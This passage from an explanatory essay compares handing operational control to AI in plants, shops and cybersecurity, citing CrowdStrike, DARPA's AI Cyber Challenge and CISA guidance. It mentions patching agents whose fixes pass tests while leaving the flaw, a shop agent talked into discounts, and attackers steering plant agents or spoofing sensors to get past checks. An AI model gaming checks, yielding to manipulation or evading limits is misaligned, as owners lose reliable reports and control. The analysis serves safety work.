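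The opposing view is that outcomes reveal too little about rare failures. The bionic pancreas trial had too few episodes of severe low blood sugar for a useful comparison. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that when an agent completes a task once, this shows the task is possible but gives little evidence about the worst cases. If a cooling plant has run well through a mild spring, its owner likewise needs evidence other than more mild days to expect the same in a heatwave.

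Knowing why a system failed can help its owner predict where it will fail next. In OpenAI's tests, the gap between the two kinds of task fell from 6 percentage points to 0.75 after the company removed every run in which the model's written reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. The results had revealed a problem, and the reasoning suggested where else to look, even though it rarely included a decision to do less.

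The first view seems right for frequent, minor failures, such as a setpoint that wastes a little electricity. The owner can count them, compare versions and update every week. A week's results are far too few to assess rare, serious failures, and current tools can't reliably find reasons inside the model to trust it. An outside limit, such as the server room's temperature check, provides a reason that remains valid after every update. No comparable limit would stop an agent from wrongly renewing a prescription or writing to a regulator in an employee's name. An owner who updates such an agent every week will never have much evidence about its rarest mistakes.

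## How does this differ from giving AI control in cybersecurity?

Most of the evidence so far concerns how often a controller fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. In cybersecurity, an attacker deliberately chooses conditions that will make it fail, so a low failure rate is much less reassuring. The two settings also tend to differ in five other ways.

| Question | Running a plant, laboratory or shop | Defending computer systems |
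|---|---|---|
| Does an opponent choose the inputs? | Usually not, though a shop's customers can | Yes |
| How fast must the controller act? | The process sets the pace, from milliseconds in a tokamak to days in a wheat field | The attacker sets the pace, and may need only minutes |
| Can the owner observe success? | Often, from a sensor or an energy bill | Rarely, because a quiet month can mean good defence, no attack or an intruder nobody noticed |
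| Can the owner undo an action? | Settings yes, doses and chemical batches no | Patches and blocked accounts mostly yes, leaked data no |
| What could the access do if misused? | Whatever the equipment or account allows | Often anything at all on every machine the tool protects |
| Who bears the damage? | Mainly the owner, staff, customers and neighbours | Often thousands of organisations that share the same software |

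Every row has exceptions, and some security jobs are safer to delegate than some jobs in a plant or a clinic.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let $x$ be an input to the controller, such as a set of sensor readings or an email, and let $L(x)$ be the loss that results from the controller's response. If $x$ comes up in a share $p(x)$ of decisions in ordinary operation, the expected loss per decision is

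$$\sum_x p(x)\,L(x).$$

A disastrous response to a very rare input adds little to this sum. An attacker can ignore those shares. If $A$ is the set of inputs that the attacker can both find and supply, the loss per decision approaches

$$\max_{x\in A} L(x),$$

however rarely that input would occur by itself.

Suppose a controller acts 288 times a day, fails on 1 input in 10,000, and costs its owner $1,000 per failure. By chance, it fails about once every 35 days, for an average loss of $28.80 a day. An attacker who knows one of the bad inputs and can supply it every time causes 288 failures in a day, a loss of $288,000. Even if that happened on only one day in 1,000, it would add $288 a day to the expected loss, ten times the loss from chance failures.

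The attacker first has to find a bad input, and trying random ones takes 10,000 attempts on average. On the live controller, which accepts one input every five minutes, that takes about 35 days, and the owner might notice the odd readings. On a stolen copy that handles one input a second, it takes less than three hours and the owner sees nothing.

If the controller were ten times as reliable, chance failures would cost only $2.88 a day. The attacker would need about 28 hours with the copy instead of three, but could then do as much damage as before. Limiting the loss from any single failure to less than $50 would cut the chance losses to at most $1.44 a day and the attacker's damage to at most $14,400.

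A long record without failures is weak evidence of safety against an attacker. By the rule of three, 30,000 decisions without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in ordinary operation is below about 1 in 10,000, but an attacker needs to find only one input that causes a failure. A more useful test is to have people or software play the attacker and search for the worst input.

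### What CrowdStrike gave up for speed

Engineers can measure how fast a server room warms up and build a controller that keeps pace with it, but they can't do this for an attacker. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* quotes Jamie Thomas of IBM as saying that the time needed to exploit a flaw has fallen from days to as little as 29 minutes. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026) estimates that a typical firm takes 10 to 14 days to install patches. Comparing the fastest attacks with ordinary patching is a little unfair, and both figures come from people whose companies sell security services. But even an attack that took a hundred times as long as the fastest ones would finish before a typical firm installed the patch.

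One response is to let software contain an intrusion without waiting for a person. The consultancy Booz Allen advises companies to approve some actions in advance, such as cutting a compromised computer off from the network, according to ExecutiveBiz. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $100 and missing an intrusion costs $1 million, isolation pays once the chance of an intrusion exceeds about 1 in 10,000. The same rule would be reckless for a computer that runs a plant's pumps, because isolating it on a false alarm could do as much harm as an attack. An attacker who knows the rule could also trigger false alarms to make the defender shut down its own machines.

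CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates to the company's security software. Changes to the program itself, including the AI models inside it, went through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own computers, then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. New rules for recognising attacks took a faster route, designed for "operational speed". Software checked these rules, but they then went out without a staged rollout.

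On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty rule that crashed Windows on about 8.5 million devices, by Microsoft's estimate. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. Much of the damage therefore fell on patients and passengers, who had no say in how CrowdStrike released its updates.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a rule that referred to 21 pieces of data when the program supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. The company's tests and four earlier rules of the same type had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program had never needed to read it. The success of those four releases was therefore no evidence that the program could handle a rule that required a specific value there.

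No AI decided to send the CrowdStrike update. The company's engineers write the rules in these updates, and the company keeps the rules separate from its AI models. But an AI that wrote the rules would send them out through the same system, and could send many more.

If CrowdStrike had sent the rule to 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The crash came the next time Windows sent the program a message of the relevant kind, so a ten-minute pause, short even compared with a 29-minute attack, would probably have revealed it. A fault that slowly uses up a computer's memory would need a longer pause, but CrowdStrike could have kept most of the speed and gained much of the protection. It has since added stages to its rollouts and given customers more control over when they receive new rules.

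### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software repair seems to be a part of security where success is easy to observe, because an input that used to crash the program either still crashes it or doesn't. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge to test how much of this work AI could do alone. It ended in August 2025.

In the final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. An owner who used only one system should expect to find and patch fewer. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent an average of about $152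 per task, including tasks that produced no working patch.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's announcement reported 18 of these and 11 patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a later count of 25 flaws, 12 of them patched.

Zhang and colleagues found that reliability decided much of the contest. The winner, Team Atlanta, built most of its lead after close rivals had stopped working. The systems that finished second and third showed no activity after the third and fourth of the seven phases, respectively. About half of the planted flaws could be found with a single basic technique, so a simple system that kept running would have ranked in the top three.

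They then checked whether patches that pass automatic tests are correct. They gave two simple coding agents the planted flaws, with an input that triggered each one, and tested whether each patched program built, still crashed and did its normal job. Two people then reviewed every patch that had passed, and judged 20 of one agent's 53 patches wrong (38%) and 26 of the other's 57 (46%). Some patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

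Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Among the entrants' own systems, the share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100%. Before submitting each patch, the team with 100% attacked the patched program with varied inputs for five minutes, among other checks. Zhang and colleagues think this team may also have patched easier flaws.

The time it takes to check patches may matter more than the error rates. The two agents' model fees came to $341, or about $3 for each patch that passed the automatic tests. Reviewing those 110 patches took two person-weeks, or about 44 minutes each, assuming a 40-hour week. People therefore took about as long to check a patch as the competition's systems took to submit one.

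Newer models have the same problem. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Northwestern University study of 112 real flaws. The newest model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but only about 61% of its patches passed the tests the software's maintainers wrote for their own fix. The researchers call a patch that stops the crash but leaves the flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because the owner believes the problem is gone. That seems a little strong, since such a patch does stop an attacker who has only the known crash-causing input. The 61% may be slightly too low, because the scoring rejected at least one correct fix whose own test clashed with the maintainers' test file.

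Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, were more pessimistic. They asked two leading models of 2026 to patch six serious flaws, and the models rarely blocked every way of reaching the flaw without changing how the program behaved. They conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to do harm than to fix known flaws. But they chose unusually complex flaws, so this conclusion may not extend to the routine repairs that make up most of a company's backlog.

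Few organisations let AI install patches by itself. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* (2026), Marcelo Oliveira of the code-hosting company GitHub describes an agent that writes a fix, then reruns the scan that found the flaw and the project's own tests. Oliveira says GitHub is accountable for the quality of its suggestions, but customers decide which ones to accept. The agent therefore does not have operational control. Oliveira also says that customers with an earlier version fixed their backlog of flaws four times as fast as people working alone, but this figure does not measure whether the fixes were correct.

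Several members of Team Atlanta now work on a flaw-finding system at Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a trial of that system on six open-source projects in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The system produced 9,791 potential problems, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Software removed duplicates and sorted the rest, security specialists checked them, and the maintainers then received 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. They had fixed 55 of the problems by 15 November 2026. The 99% that were filtered out included duplicates as well as mistakes, so that figure isn't an error rate, but the maintainers would have had to do the sorting themselves if the system had reported to them directly.

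The security company Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's final, publishes a running count of its AI-assisted work. Its *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential flaws. Of these, 466 (23%) had led to a fix that the project accepted, and fixes for another 213 were waiting for a decision.

### When the security job is the safer one

Engineers can try a patch on a copy of a program, run thousands of tests overnight and restore the old version if something breaks. Nobody can test an insulin dose on a copy of the patient, and a spoiled chemical batch can't be recovered. Writing patches for review can therefore be a better task to delegate to an AI than choosing doses, even though only the patches have to withstand an attacker.

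Searching a copy of the code for flaws is safer still, because it requires only permission to read and a mistake usually just wastes time, though that time may be other people's. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped accepting security reports for all of July 2026 because they needed a rest, according to Centrum.cz. Google has suspended one of its reward programmes for a similar reason, after a rise in invalid reports, many of them apparently written by AI.

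Isolating an employee's laptop is also easy to reverse. Physical controllers can still be worth having, as the diabetes trials show, but their owners have to prevent mistakes that a software team could correct afterwards.

Rollback has limits in software too. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty rule after 78 minutes, but by then many computers were stuck restarting. It took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99% of its Windows installations to come back online. Owners also roll back only changes they know are bad. If a patch hides a flaw, they have no reason to look again, and by the time someone does, an attacker may have copied data that nobody can make secret again.

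### Opponents outside cybersecurity

A shop agent has no attackers in the usual sense, but its customers choose what it reads. Suppose an agent has 50 conversations a day and grants an absurd discount in 1 out of 1,000, or about once every 20 days. If a customer finds a wording that reliably gets the discount and posts it online, all 50 of the next day's customers can use it. In Project Vend, Anthropic's employees similarly talked the shop agent, Claudius, into discounts. Once customers can learn from each other's successes, the average failure rate no longer predicts the loss. An improvement loop that exploits an error in its metric can also push losses towards the worst case, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

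A plant's controller usually reads sensors that outsiders can't touch. But if an attacker gets in, false readings can mislead both the AI and its runtime check. In the server room that must stay below 27 degrees, the check lets the AI act at 25.5 or lower. If an attacker makes the sensor read three degrees too low, the check still approves actions when the room is really at 28.5, and the temperature could reach 30. A separate thermostat that has no network connection and switches on the cooling at 27 would still work, although the room might get slightly warmer than 27 before the cooling took effect.

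Obscurity used to give industrial equipment some protection. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort needed to attack it often deterred attackers, and that AI is now lowering this barrier while also giving defenders new tools. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met all their objectives in Booz Allen's tests in an isolated industrial laboratory, although InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that people had to approve each risky or physical action. Plants outside the laboratory are already targets, and *Iranian Cyber Operations Enter a Dangerous New Phase*, a summary by the security vendor Anomali, describes an August 2026 warning from five American agencies about AI-assisted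 attacks on industrial controllers.

A model that runs a plant may make the plant easier to attack, because the model already has the necessary expertise and access. An attacker who can steer it doesn't need to understand the machinery. How much the attacker gains depends on the kind of controller. A neural network that can only choose a cooling setpoint between two limits is of little use, while a general-purpose agent with an engineer's login could be used against everything that engineer can reach. Booz Allen (2026) reports that one of 18 models it tested could carry out a whole intrusion without human guidance, though it announced this alongside a product for defending against such models.

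On 3 December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government agencies, from seven countries in all, published joint guidance on this overlap, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance isn't binding, but it covers attacks and ordinary failures together, which suits plants better than treating them separately.

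CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It is more open to small predictive models close to the machines. For any AI that takes part in control, it recommends testing away from the live plant first, setting thresholds at which conventional automation or manual control takes over, and recording the AI's actions under its own identity. It also recommends that staff remain able to check the AI's output by other means, such as a second sensor or their own senses.

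Two of the recommendations fit poorly with operational control. CISA prefers sending data out of the plant's network to the AI over giving the AI standing access to the network. This closes a route for attackers, but if data can only flow outwards, an AI outside the plant can only advise. Google's cooling controller sends its instructions from the cloud, so it needs inbound access. An owner who wants direct control could run the model inside the plant, or open a channel that accepts only a few setpoints and checks each one on site, much as Google's second layer of verification does.

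CISA also wants owners to limit how much control AI has without a human in the loop. It notes that when an AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. CISA suggests calling in a person when a reading crosses a safety threshold. This is more promising than having a person approve every action, given how poorly people did in Anthropic's approval experiment.

### Which safeguards carry over

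Safeguards that limit what a system can do generally work both in cybersecurity and outside it, but estimates of what the system will probably do are much less useful once someone is trying to make it fail.

| Safeguard | In ordinary operation | Against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Outside limits, such as spending caps and setpoint ranges | Reduce the loss from any single mistake | Carry over if the attacker can't change them |
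| Runtime check and fallback controller | Stop actions that could break a limit | Carry over if they have their own sensors and credentials |
| Least privilege | Keeps accidents small | Carries over and matters more, because a thief can use every permission the model has |
| A long clean record | Gives a fair estimate of the failure rate in familiar conditions | Doesn't carry over, because the attacker picks unfamiliar conditions |
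| A deliberate search for the worst input | Finds faults that might take years to appear by chance | Carries over, but has to continue because attackers keep searching |
| Staged rollout | Can take weeks | Carries over with stages of minutes or hours, though machines still waiting for a fix stay exposed |
| Rollback | Restores settings, but not doses or batches | Restores programs, but not the secrecy of stolen data |
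| Human approval | Suits rare decisions that can wait | Suits patches, but is often too slow for containing an intrusion |
| Data that flows only out of the plant | Prevents an outside AI from controlling the plant directly | Closes a route into the plant |
| Logs that the AI can't edit | Let the owner reconstruct a failure | Carry over if the attacker can't edit them either |
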